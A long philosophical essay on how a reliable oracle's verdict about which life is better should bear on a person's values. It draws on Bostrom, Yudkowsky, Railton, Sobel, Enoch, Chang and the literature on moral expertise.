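# An oracle that knows what is better: how its answers should change human values

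## What are the oracle and the genie, and what are they asked?

In the literature on machine ethics, an oracle is an adviser that only answers questions, while a genie carries out one high-level command in the world and then waits for another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on how people might keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes his definitions. Usage varies; for example, Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats oracles as a subtype of genie.

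Bostrom thought an oracle and a genie differed little in what they could ultimately bring about. Someone can ask an oracle for the easiest way to do something, follow the instructions, and get roughly the result a genie would have produced. The important difference for ethics is who acts. A person has to decide what to do about an oracle's answer before it can change anything in the world, and she may do nothing.

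Suppose an oracle's only expertise is in what is better. Given two lives, two acts or two futures, it reliably picks the better one. It says only "A is better than B" and gives no reasons. It could be a machine, a god or an unusually wise person.

A successful lawyer who likes her work well enough asks this oracle whether it is better for her to stay in practice or become a teacher. The oracle answers "teach", but she cares little for teaching. People usually dismiss unwelcome advice because the adviser may well be wrong, but she can't do that with the oracle. It is much less clear how her values should now change, if at all.

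### Wishes, and Fred's diamond

The genie of folklore grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, using an imaginary device with no mind, the Outcome Pump. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its owner only sees that outcome. It can also shift odds. Suppose the pump resets time with probability 99% when a fair coin lands heads, and 1% when it lands tails. Heads then survives 1% of the time and tails 99%, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

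The owner's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and he is in a wheelchair, so he cannot go in. He can't instruct the pump in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump has a Regret Button, and its settings make any future in which the owner presses it extremely improbable, but a burning beam flattens him before he can reach it. Even if he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

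He never thought to exclude the explosion because people do not even consider plans that they would find appalling. He wanted his mother out of the building, but he also wanted her alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends. He would have given up the family dog for her, though he would rather have kept the dog too. Every patch to the wish writes down one more of his judgements, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it leaves out any part of a human morality. A safe genie would have to share all the criteria by which the wisher judges outcomes, and then the wisher could simply tell it to do what he should wish for. (In a note of 2024 he insisted that the argument concerns how complex human values are, and that he never meant it to show that a machine could not understand them.)

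Yudkowsky's safe genie works from the wisher's own criteria, and there are proposals to build a machine that acts on what people would want. The lawyer instead asked what *is* better for her, and it takes an argument to show that this matches what her own criteria favor. If it does, the oracle may have exactly the knowledge that the pump lacks, and a genie with that knowledge and the right motives would be safe.

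They are equivalent in an easy case from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him learn from his mistake. Most of these are ways a genie could help. An oracle can only advise, and a verdict alone does not let Fred look inside the boxes.

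Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing Fred box A doesn't help him, even though he asked for it. Fred will be disappointed, and would have been happier with box B. He will later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess. And if he had known the facts, he would have chosen B. All four reasons favour box B, so in Fred's case we don't need to decide which of them matters.

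In the lawyer's case, these may differ. Perhaps she would be happier in a classroom. Perhaps in ten years she would look back without regret, but by then teaching would have changed her, and the beam that lands on the pump's owner shows that a person can lack regret even when things have gone badly. It is doubtful, though, that she chose law as a mistaken guess about how to get something else she wanted. If she did (say she wants work whose good effects she can see, and is wrong about where to find it), then she is in Fred's position. The oracle has told her which box holds the diamond, and her values can stay as they are. The case is harder if she does not much want what teaching offers.

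Yudkowsky has a rough measure for this, which he calls distance. It is short if a person would readily agree once someone explained the answer, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if her present self could not understand the answer. Fred's distance from box B is very short. The lawyer cannot tell from the word "teach" how far she is from agreeing with it.

### What "better" can mean

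"Which is better?" is an incomplete question, much as "Get my mother out of the building!" is an incomplete wish. The lawyer asked what is better *for her*, which is a question about her own good, or well-being. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, calls the general kind of value involved non-moral goodness, and he treats moral and aesthetic value as other kinds. People argue about non-moral goodness when they argue over which kinds of lives are good to lead.

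She could have asked what is morally better, and the answer might have been different. If the local school cannot find a history teacher and her firm could replace her within a week, teaching may be morally better even if it makes her miserable. But if she is the only lawyer in the district who takes asylum cases, teaching may be morally worse even though she would flourish in it.

Or she could have asked what is better overall, considering her own good, her duties and everything else. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "should" in this all-things-considered way, both for whether to eat a cupcake and for whether to go back to graduate school. When an oracle compares two whole futures, the question may not be asked for anyone in particular, and in that case "better overall" is a ranking of states of the world.

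A true answer to one of these questions can mislead someone who had another in mind. If the oracle means that teaching is morally better and the lawyer thinks it means she would be happier teaching, she comes away with a false belief even though the oracle is reliable. Which question is asked also affects how strange her indifference looks. It is unsurprising when a person doesn't care about a duty, but odder when she doesn't care about something that is good for her, as part of how well her own life goes.

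### Acting on a verdict, believing it, valuing what it recommends

Suppose the question is clear. The lawyer can act on the oracle's verdict by handing in her notice and enrolling on a training course. She might do that without being convinced, as people carry an umbrella because of a forecast they doubt. She can also believe that teaching would be better for her and still be working as a lawyer next year, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. If she acts or believes only because the oracle gave that answer, she is deferring to it. There are different kinds of deference, and not all of them deserve the same treatment.

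She can also come to value teaching, which means caring about teaching itself. It would then matter to her whether a particular class had understood the causes of a war, and she would feel a loss if she had to stop. A verdict can immediately lead her to act and believe, but it is much harder to see how such a short answer could make her care.

Carlsmith gives an extreme example in which philosophers prove that what everyone should do, all things considered, is maximize the amount of helium. Some people follow the proof but have no desire to act on it. Others dutifully make helium because it is right, though they see nothing attractive in it. They might look for things to like about helium, raise their children to like it, or, failing that, rewire their own brains. He suggests that, on one view of value, knowing what one should do is like knowing which minor-league baseball player has the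 best batting average, in that one can know it without caring. Carlsmith wonders whether the story makes sense, since it is hard to imagine a discovery that proved helium to be the highest good without also showing what is good about it. The lawyer's case avoids this difficulty, because many people can list what is good about teaching and still not want to teach.

### Realism, subjectivism and reflective equilibrium

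Realists about value can say that "teach" could be true even if the lawyer would never come to care, because they think some things are better than others whatever anyone wants or would want. Sharon Street, a critic of realism, defines it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) as the claim that at least some truths about value do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes. A realist can still let the lawyer's tastes count. If enjoyment is good for people, then whether teaching is good for her depends partly on whether she would enjoy it, but the fact that enjoyment is good does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists disagree about whether understanding what is good must move a person. Those Carlsmith calls externalists think the lawyer could understand everything, including why teaching is better, and remain unmoved. Internalist realists think anyone who fully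 understood what is good would feel drawn to it. Carlsmith likes the internalist view more but finds it harder to believe, because facts seem to move people only by connecting with something they already care about, and the internalist view requires that facts be able to remake a person's motives from any starting point.

Subjectivists hold that what is better for someone, or what she should do, depends on her own attitudes. A version based only on what people ask for would imply that Fred should get the empty box. The versions that Carlsmith takes most seriously, called idealizing subjectivism, appeal instead to what a person would care about, or want herself to do, if she fully and vividly understood the world and the consequences of her actions. On such a view, "teach" is true because the lawyer, with that understanding, would want to teach, or would want her present self to. Her values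 cannot differ from the truth for ever, since the truth is whatever her values would become with that understanding. On the simplest version of the view, an ideally coherent machine that wants nothing except paperclips should make paperclips, even if it has to kill someone to do it. Other people can fight it or bargain with it, but they cannot show that it has made a mistake about what matters.

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to think about such questions, and both realists and subjectivists can use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls proposed that people start from their considered judgements, those they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the result. They then look for general principles that would account for these judgements, and revise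 judgements and principles until the two agree. The narrow version allows only small corrections to the starting judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, people also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields, and they may revise any judgement. Even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points", and Rawls accepted that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. A principle or theory affects the outcome only once the person reflecting accepts it, so the verdict "teach" cannot overrule the lawyer from outside. It can change her mind only through something she already accepts, presumably her belief that the oracle is reliable. She may well be surer of that than of her lukewarm opinion of teaching, and reflection could then lead her to revise the opinion. But the method adjusts judgements, so she might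 revise her opinion without beginning to care about teaching.

### The puzzle

The lawyer would naturally test the advice against her values. Railton gave a well-known reason for this in 1986. He argued that whatever is good for a person must connect with something he would find at least somewhat attractive, and that an account of his good without this connection would be "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo starts from this claim in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* and gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these things are good for her anyway. By the same standard, the lawyer should reject the advice, because she feels very little when she considers teaching.

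The strength of that reason depends on how one reads Railton, who added the proviso that the person be rational and aware. On a strict reading, nothing is good for someone unless she values that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too demanding. Babies, cats and dogs do not value anything in the full sense, yet their health is good for them. And a person who spends her life eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment, but does not value these experiences, is surely better off than someone who stares at a wall. He requires only some positive feeling connected with the thing. Ann has no such feeling, and the lawyer, who has never taught, may not know what she would feel in front of a class.

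She also can't easily dismiss the answer as absurd. Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Carlsmith, *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), defends realism against this worry. It argues that people can be confident that they should not maximize helium, because they know that well-being matters and helium does not, and they don't need a theory that ties value to their own attitudes to know this. Yet they should leave room for truths that would surprise them even after ideal reflection. Chappell gives some credence to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, although he is nearly certain that he would never come to believe it. "Teach" is a milder surprise of this kind, since many sensible people believe it.

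Sending the answer back raises a further difficulty. A reliable oracle would not have given an answer that failed the correct test. So either the lawyer's values already favour teaching in some way she has not noticed, as Fred's favoured box B, or her present values are not the test. Suppose nothing she already wants favours teaching. If her present values are the test, she should reject the answer. If the answer is right, her values should change, but she can judge whether the change would be an improvement only by the values she is supposed to revise.

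## What would make the oracle's answer true?

If the lawyer's present values don't make the oracle's answer true, something else must, and subjectivists and realists disagree about what. If subjectivists are right, the oracle would need to understand psychology extremely well to work out what the lawyer would want with better information. If realists are right, it would need to know which things are worth having, and it couldn't learn that from psychology alone.

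### What she would want if she knew

The oracle could most easily report what the lawyer wants now, but people sometimes want things that do them no good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People can also be indifferent to things that would do them good, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it at the first bite. If the lawyer's indifference to teaching is like that, it has very little bearing on whether teaching would be better for her.

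Sobel traces the usual remedy to John Stuart Mill, who proposed leaving such questions to people who know both options. On this view, if someone fully acquainted with two lives prefers one for its own sake, apart from moral considerations, that life is better for her. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, asked instead what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters because the lawyer can look up a teacher's salary and hours and still have no idea how it feels to lose control of a class. Sometimes, though, a plain fact is enough to change what someone wants. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, remarks that he would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

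The most explicit version of the ideal adviser account comes from Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, who drew on Richard Brandt's earlier work on "rational desire". It goes in steps:

1. Take an actual person, A. Give her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of her own body, psychology, circumstances and history, and of the laws that govern them. She now also makes no mistakes in choosing means to her ends. Railton calls the result A+.
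2. Ask A+ what she would want her ordinary self to want, or to seek, if she were to find herself back in A's actual situation.
3. Whatever she would want in this way reflects what Railton calls an objective interest of A, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy such an interest.
4. A+ can also rank the possibilities, and her ranking gives the "better" and "worse" that the oracle needs.

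The second step relies on advice because A+ has different needs from A. For example, A+ doesn't need more information because she already has all of it, but she might well want the lawyer to spend a week in a school before resigning.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though he knows how unappealing Lonnie finds them. Tad, a second traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Railton says Tad recovers because his wants matched his interests. Tad's *belief* that they matched would not explain his recovery, since Lonnie could believe the same about the milk and stay just as listless.

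The account appeals mainly because it explains how a person can be badly wrong about her own good without letting somebody else's values decide what is good for her. The lawyer might be like Lonnie, craving what is familiar.

Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have them because he knows those facts, but his wish doesn't make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares him to a perfectly informed physicist who gives an event a one-in-five chance of happening. The physicist's opinion doesn't fix the chance. Many subjectivists disagree and think the right sort of desire is itself what makes a thing good for someone. The oracle would say "teach" in the same cases either way, but if Railton is right, it could study the real lawyer and never have to consult an imaginary one.

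Railton also accepts that some people may be put together so that they need something cruel or philistine to flourish. He would rather call such things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than deny that they could be part of anyone's good. So an oracle that reports accurately on a person's own good may recommend things that decent people find repulsive.

### Can one mind hold both lives?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices much like the lawyer's: a religious or secular life, the arts or business, a life that develops the intellect or one that develops empathy. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what she finds in it. After twenty years, the litigator and the teacher would each judge the other's career by tastes she had acquired in her own. An ideal adviser has to appreciate both careers,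 and Rosati doubts that anyone could do so from a single point of view.

Sobel made a related objection in 1994, using first kisses. Suppose an adviser must know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like. After experiencing one, the adviser can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. One could wipe her memory before each kiss and restore all the memories at the end. But she would then be recalling each first kiss as someone used to kissing, and it isn't obvious that she could still weigh it as it was. The lawyer's case has the same problem. Not knowing whether one will get through the first year of teaching is part of what that year is like, and an adviser who has already lived the whole career does know.

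Loeb thought difficulties of this kind made full-information theories untenable, but in 2009 Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he admitted that he had not removed all the objections to them. Some versions also require less. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only perfectly accurate imagination, and that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs.

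Railton offers a different solution. People often know how someone's desires would change if she learned one more thing. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so one might extrapolate step by step to A+, provided the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls a big "if". He adds that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, and that a general theory of how the two vary together could replace the imaginary adviser.

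An oracle might have such a theory, but a theory of what someone with particular knowledge would want has nothing to predict if no one could have that knowledge, as with first kisses. The objection is weaker for choices between similar lives. The lawyer could teach two evenings a week while keeping her practice, and she would then know a fair amount about both. The objection is strongest for the choices where a person would most want an oracle, such as whether to enter a convent.

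### Why listen to the informed self?

Rosati also asks why the informed self's opinion should have any authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports one of her arguments, that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. A person's ideals can conflict with her current motives.

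Suppose the lawyer is impatient with children and wishes she weren't. An adviser who takes her impatience as given will probably tell her to keep practicing law, but part of her question was whether to become more patient.

Beaulieu replies that ideals are part of a person's motives. The adviser would then inherit the wish for patience along with the impatience, and could take both into account. This helps, but the two motives would lead her to recommend different careers, and she may still not know which should take priority even if she learns more about schools.

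Sobel is less worried about authority in general. Sobel argues that a person who likes butter pecan ice cream as soon as she tries it has no reason to feel that this good was foisted on her. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and only a "genuinely weird person" would refuse because the desires she'd form in response seemed threateningly alien. That is right about restaurants, where the visitor still judges the food by her own tastes. It is less reassuring if becoming informed would also give her new tastes.

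### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch objected in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no good reason to improve people's desires. Sobel's paper, a reply to Enoch, sets out the objection. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to change her watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, cleaning it would be pointless, since whatever it read would be correct. Similarly, if the lawyer's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should correct them first. Correcting them seems sensible only if they can be right or wrong about what is good for her, and then her good would not depend on them. So Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. Actual desires give absurd answers, and idealized desires give better ones only by tacitly assuming realism.

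He says that giving better answers isn't enough of a defence, because one could rig up any number of theories to give the right answers. It also isn't enough that people ordinarily trust their desires more when they are well informed, since they may do so because they are implicitly realists, who treat informed desires as good evidence. He exempts subjectivists who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealized desires as a replacement. Sobel points out that several of the best-known subjectivists had presented their theories in this way, so the concession is a large one.

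Sobel's answer is that a desire based on ignorance is for the thing as the person falsely imagines it, not as it is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, careful testers would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she hadn't just brushed her teeth. They could do this double-blind, without favouring any flavour themselves. They want her to get right what each flavour tastes like, which isn't a fact about which flavour is good independently of her liking it. Similarly, if the lawyer's picture of teaching comes from a film about an inspiring teacher, or from her own worst year at school, her feelings are about something other than teaching as it is.

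Enoch wasn't persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he again starts from how these philosophers privilege some of our responses over others. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that both sides overlooked the quite different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory.

Sobel seems to have shown that a subjectivist can want people to be well informed without secretly being a realist. But his reason for this supports only giving them an accurate forecast. Philosophers often want the ideal self to be calm, empathetic, consistent and free of bias as well, and those improvements need a separate defence. He also says that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it doesn't guarantee a perfect forecast, so the problem of first kisses remains.

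### Too many ideal selves

An accurate forecast of both careers might leave the lawyer wanting both, for different reasons. Idealizing subjectivism therefore also needs a process that starts with her muddled values and ends with a definite set, which count as hers *because* she would hold them at the end.

Adding knowledge while keeping values the same would be easy for a machine whose only goal was written down in one place. Engineers could leave the goal alone, and they could have read it before they started to learn what was valuable relative to the machine. The lawyer has no such goal. She likes winning, hates noise, still admires her old history teacher, and wants her father's approval but wishes she didn't. No one can instruct the process to improve her knowledge while keeping her values the same, because on this view her values are whatever the process produces.

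Full information leaves more possibilities open than one might hope, because the order in which a person learns the facts can affect what she ends up valuing. If she sits in on a failing school before she reads the memoirs of happy teachers, she may end up with different values than if she had read the memoirs first. Values do develop this way in real lives. For example, a person might fall in love with someone who reads the Stoics and become a Stoic herself over the next ten years.

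A fully informed version of the lawyer would also be very strange, with a memory and an imagination far beyond any human being's. It might recommend a life that she finds pointless and tell her, regretfully, that she can't grasp the appeal. It may have seen something precious, or its judgment may have gone wrong. A single book can raise the same doubt. Suppose a memoir, accurate in every line, leaves nearly all its readers caring only about money, and they say that it opened their eyes. It is hard to know whether the lawyer's ideal self ought to read it, though "full information" seems to imply that she must.

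The facts don't determine which process is right, because they don't determine how much consistency matters when it would mean giving up a conviction she cherishes, or whether she should trust her calm judgements over her passionate ones. She may be torn about which process to trust most. Even if she does trust one, it would be strange if she could be wrong about everything except how to correct her mistakes. If she asks which process her ideal self would choose, she has to say which ideal self she means. The approval of the person who comes out of a process doesn't help much, because victims of competent brainwashing are grateful too. Adding safeguards only postpones the problem, since a committee of her copies could check every step and a larger committee could check the first, with no natural place to stop.

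The oracle could still answer particular questions. Perhaps every process worth considering would favour teaching, even if the resulting selves disagreed about God or opera. Most people's possible ideal selves presumably agree that spending one's life eating bricks would be a mistake. "Better" can be vague and still have clear cases, as "bald" does. On this tolerant view, the oracle can say "better" when nearly all the possible selves agree, and it should say that there is no answer when they are evenly split.

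When the ideal selves are split, they could vote. Each would rank the careers, and the lawyer should choose the career with the most points. Extreme selves would tend to cancel one another out. But different voting rules can produce different winners, and even with the best rule, it isn't clear why the lawyer should care about the result. The selves who voted for teaching may have had contradictory reasons, and she may share none of them.

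A more attractive proposal gives the choice to the actual lawyer. Suppose she could see all her ideal selves, each informed and coherent, and each with a plan for her life. She would choose one to become, and she should do what that self would want her to do. The chosen self is like a trustee, who looks after a beneficiary's interests rather than simply carrying out her present wishes. The lawyer can't switch freely between ideal selves, because once she has enrolled on the course, any later ideal self has to take into account that commitment and what it would take to break it.

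This proposal gives the final choice to the ignorant person whose judgement idealization was supposed to correct, which is an obvious objection to it. But her ignorance can do less harm than before, because she chooses only among candidates who have already passed every test of information and coherence. The proposal does require a fact about whom she would choose. If her choice between the teacher and the judge would change with the weather, the oracle still has no such fact to report.

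Subjectivists can also conclude, more radically, that her ideal selves' preferences are just more information for her to consider. She can admire these selves, take their advice, or find that one of them is a monster and disown it. She still has to decide what to stand for, and part of that decision makes her who she is. If so, there may be no true answer for an oracle to give until she has decided.

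### If teaching is better anyway

Realists avoid the surplus of ideal selves, because they can say that the best-placed self is the one who sees what is good. They can also answer Enoch's question easily, since they think informed desires are evidence about value, as a clean watch is evidence about the time. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a related thought in James Griffin's work, that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable or good. A realist oracle might know that understanding, friendship and useful work make a life better, and roughly how much of each the lawyer would find in a school. It could also say that a contented sadist's life is going badly for him, which Railton's adviser might be unable to say.

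How hard it is to accept realism depends partly on how much one is willing to believe in. In *Facts and values*, Railton names three arguments that have persuaded people there are no facts about value. One, which appeals to "rational determinability", is that two people could agree on every fact, reason faultlessly, and still disagree about what matters. In *Moral Realism* he replies that science is in the same position, since what it is rational for someone to believe also depends on her ends, and pure argument can't force anyone to accept scientific results. That may be so, but it puts value on a level with science only if there is some way to detect value.

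Another argument, from "internalism", is that facts about value would have to give every rational person a reason to act, and no ordinary fact can do that. Railton answers with David Hume's "sensible knave", who understands perfectly well that he is unjust and asks what that is to him. Justice is real enough, and the knave simply lacks a reason to care about it. If something similar holds for a person's own good, the externalists are right about the lawyer. Sarch (2011) in effect accepts that possibility. He examines five arguments that Rosati gave for thinking that nothing can enhance a person's well-being unless she is capable of caring about it, and he finds that none of them works. (How an answer could come to move the lawyer is a separate matter.)

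The third argument is that such facts would be too "queer" to believe in. Railton avoids this objection by holding that a person's good consists in ordinary facts about her constitution and surroundings, including what she would want. A realist who thinks teaching would be better whatever the lawyer wanted can't fully adopt that solution. He also has to explain how people could have come to know such facts, which is the problem Street's "Darwinian dilemma" raises. Natural selection has shaped what people value. If it did so without regard to the truth about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people had got much of it right. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who saw the truth, a simpler explanation is that certain values helped those ancestors have surviving children. An oracle might have some other way of knowing about value, but its listeners would still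 judge its answers with minds that evolved.

Carlsmith argues in *Subjectivism and moral authority* that realism doesn't by itself give the answer authority. Suppose pleasure is the one objective good. You could then tell a machine that wants only paperclips that it is making a mistake, but you would not yet have explained why the truth binds it. Carlsmith borrows the distinction between counsel and command, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall takes from Thomas Hobbes. If Bob is about to refuse the chemotherapy that would serve him best, you can advise him to have it, but it doesn't follow that you may order him to. A verdict about the lawyer's own good is counsel of this sort, even if it is objectively true.

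### When neither life is better

So far we have considered three answers that could be true, which are that teaching is better for her, that it is worse, or that the two careers are equally good. Railton allows for the third, since A+ can find several alternatives equally appealing. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that these aren't the only possibilities, starting from what philosophers call the small-improvement argument.

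Suppose that, after all the facts are in, neither law (L) nor teaching (T) is better for the lawyer. Let T+ be a slightly better version of the teaching job, with a commute ten minutes shorter.

1. L is not better than T, and T is not better than L.
2. T+ is better than T.
3. T+ is not better than L.
4. If L and T were equally good, anything better than T would also be better than L.

If L and T were equally good, T+ would be better than L (by 2 and 4). But T+ is not better than L (by 3). So L and T are not equally good, and neither is better than the other (by 1). The argument depends most on premise 3, which is easy to believe. If two vocations were exactly tied, a ten-minute difference in the train journey would settle the choice between them, and very few people think it could.

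Chang has another argument against concluding that the two lives can't be compared at all. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. A hopeless artist, whom she names Talentlessi, is plainly worse than Mozart, so those two are comparable. A long series of small improvements leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and Chang thinks no such improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this relation parity, a fourth alongside better, worse and equal.

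Her critics have other explanations. The argument from Talentlessi resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, and any argument that reaches a surprising conclusion through many harmless steps is suspect. John Broome thinks the cases show that "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate whether teaching is better. Or one career may be better and people can't tell which. That last explanation is plausible for humans, who are often unsure, but it doesn't work for an oracle that is supposed to know.

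An oracle that must answer "better", "worse" or "equal" may therefore have to say something false. "Equal" would be especially misleading if the careers were on a par, because the lawyer would infer that she could toss a coin and that any small bonus from her firm ought to decide the matter. She needs an oracle that can also tell her that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, or that the question has no determinate answer. This is true for subjectivists as well as realists, because a fully informed lawyer might herself be torn between two careers and stay torn even if one of them came with a shorter commute.

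| View | What the oracle reports | Is there always one answer? | Why the lawyer should care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present desires decide | What she wants now | No, her desires can conflict | She already does, though she may want something that would harm her |
| Ideal adviser account (Railton) | What she would want her actual self to seek, if she knew everything relevant | Not always: ties are possible, and there may be no adviser who can know both lives | The advice rests on facts about her own make-up and circumstances |
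| Idealizing subjectivism | What she would value after an idealizing process | Only if the acceptable processes agree | These would be her own values, if she accepts the process |
| She chooses among her ideal selves | What the ideal self she would choose to become wants for her | Only if there is a fact about which one she would choose | She would have picked the adviser herself |
| Realism | Which life is better, whatever she would want | Not if the lives are on a par or "better" is vague | It is the truth about her good, though it may leave her unmoved |

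## How could anyone tell that the oracle is reliable?

In the lawyer's story, the oracle is reliable by assumption. A real person would have to find out whether it was, and how she could do that depends partly on what makes the answers true. If "teach" means that she would want to teach once she knew both careers from experience, she can ask lawyers who took the same advice whether they are glad they did, or she can teach for a year and see how she feels. If it means that teaching is better for her whatever she would want, her feelings after a year are weaker evidence, since people can grow fond of a worse life. Moral answers are even harder to test this way, because someone who reports her employer's fraud may have done the right thing and still be miserable for years.

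### The credentials problem

In *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), Michael Cholbi identified the main difficulty. Only someone who already knows the answers to moral questions can tell whether an adviser's answers are correct, and that person doesn't need an expert. Anyone else can't tell a real expert from a fraud. Cholbi thinks non-experts can't solve this problem even if moral experts exist. Looking at how the adviser lives doesn't help much, because a person can live faithfully by the wrong principles.

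In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath said that there is no independent way to check who is right about ethics. If a weather app predicts rain within half an hour, anyone can check by going outside. People who could never make a shoe can still tell which cobbler's shoes are comfortable and last. But someone deciding whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, is right about ethics has to use her own moral judgement. The interviewers added that a person with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who navigates well, whereas a person with terrible moral judgement will probably choose advisers who share it.

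Qualifications don't show that the oracle is reliable either. Singer once proposed that moral experts are people who reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet every condition disagree with each other all the time. An oracle that had read all of moral philosophy would easily pass Singer's test, but it might be no more reliable than the professors. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi sets a stricter condition, that an expert know the correct or best moral theory. The answers of someone who met it would certainly be worth having, but nobody can check whether she meets it without knowing which theory is correct.

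McGrath allows that there may be moral experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes her argument that if there are "deep and unobvious moral facts", some people should be better placed than others to discover them. This argument gives realists a reason to expect that a good oracle is possible, but it doesn't help them recognize one.

Giving up on finding better judges also has odd consequences. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, considers a person who treats everyone as equally likely to be right about morality and gives each opinion equal weight. That person has to go along with large majorities. Sherman tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a Gallup poll found that most Americans think it is wrong. Under this policy, he would have to become confident that they are right, or find out what the rest of the world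 thinks, which could be worse for some of his other views.

Some evidence about the oracle's reliability doesn't depend on already knowing the answers. Pressed by a critic, McGrath accepted that abolitionists had good reason to trust themselves over defenders of slavery, because money from the slave trade was likely to distort their opponents' judgement. Sherman points out that nobody has independently shown that financial interests distort moral judgement in particular, but they distort so many other kinds of judgement that it would be surprising if morality were exempt. By the same reasoning, the lawyer should want to know who built the oracle and whether they would profit from its answer, for example because they run a teacher-training college. But showing that the oracle is unbiased would remove only one reason to distrust it, since an unbiased source can still be no better than chance.

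McGrath's other suggestion is more useful. If you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come to agree with you after more thought or experience, then I have some reason to think you are right where we disagree now. The lawyer could keep a record of every verdict she rejected and reconsider those verdicts in five years. A merely persuasive adviser would also do well on this test, but an oracle that only gives verdicts has less opportunity to persuade her.

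### Extending trust from the questions one can check

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He thinks something is wrong with relying on the app even if it is known to be reliable, but he doesn't think the credentials problem explains what. Someone who is a good judge of only some moral questions can test the app on those and then defer to it on the rest. A lawyer who understands promises and conflicts of interest very well could check the oracle's answers about those before asking it about the moral status of fish.

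A test must be fairly long to justify much confidence. If an oracle errs on 1% of questions, the chance that it answers 300 in a row correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the lawyer asks 300 questions whose answers she knows and the oracle gets them all right, she can be reasonably confident that it errs less than 1% of the time on questions like those. But she found those questions easy, and she wants to use the oracle on hard ones.

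Her answer key may also contain mistakes. Suppose she is wrong about 5 questions in every 100. A perfect oracle would then score 95%, while one that had only learned to predict her opinions would score 100%. She should therefore be pleased if the oracle sometimes disagrees with her, provided that she later sees she was wrong.

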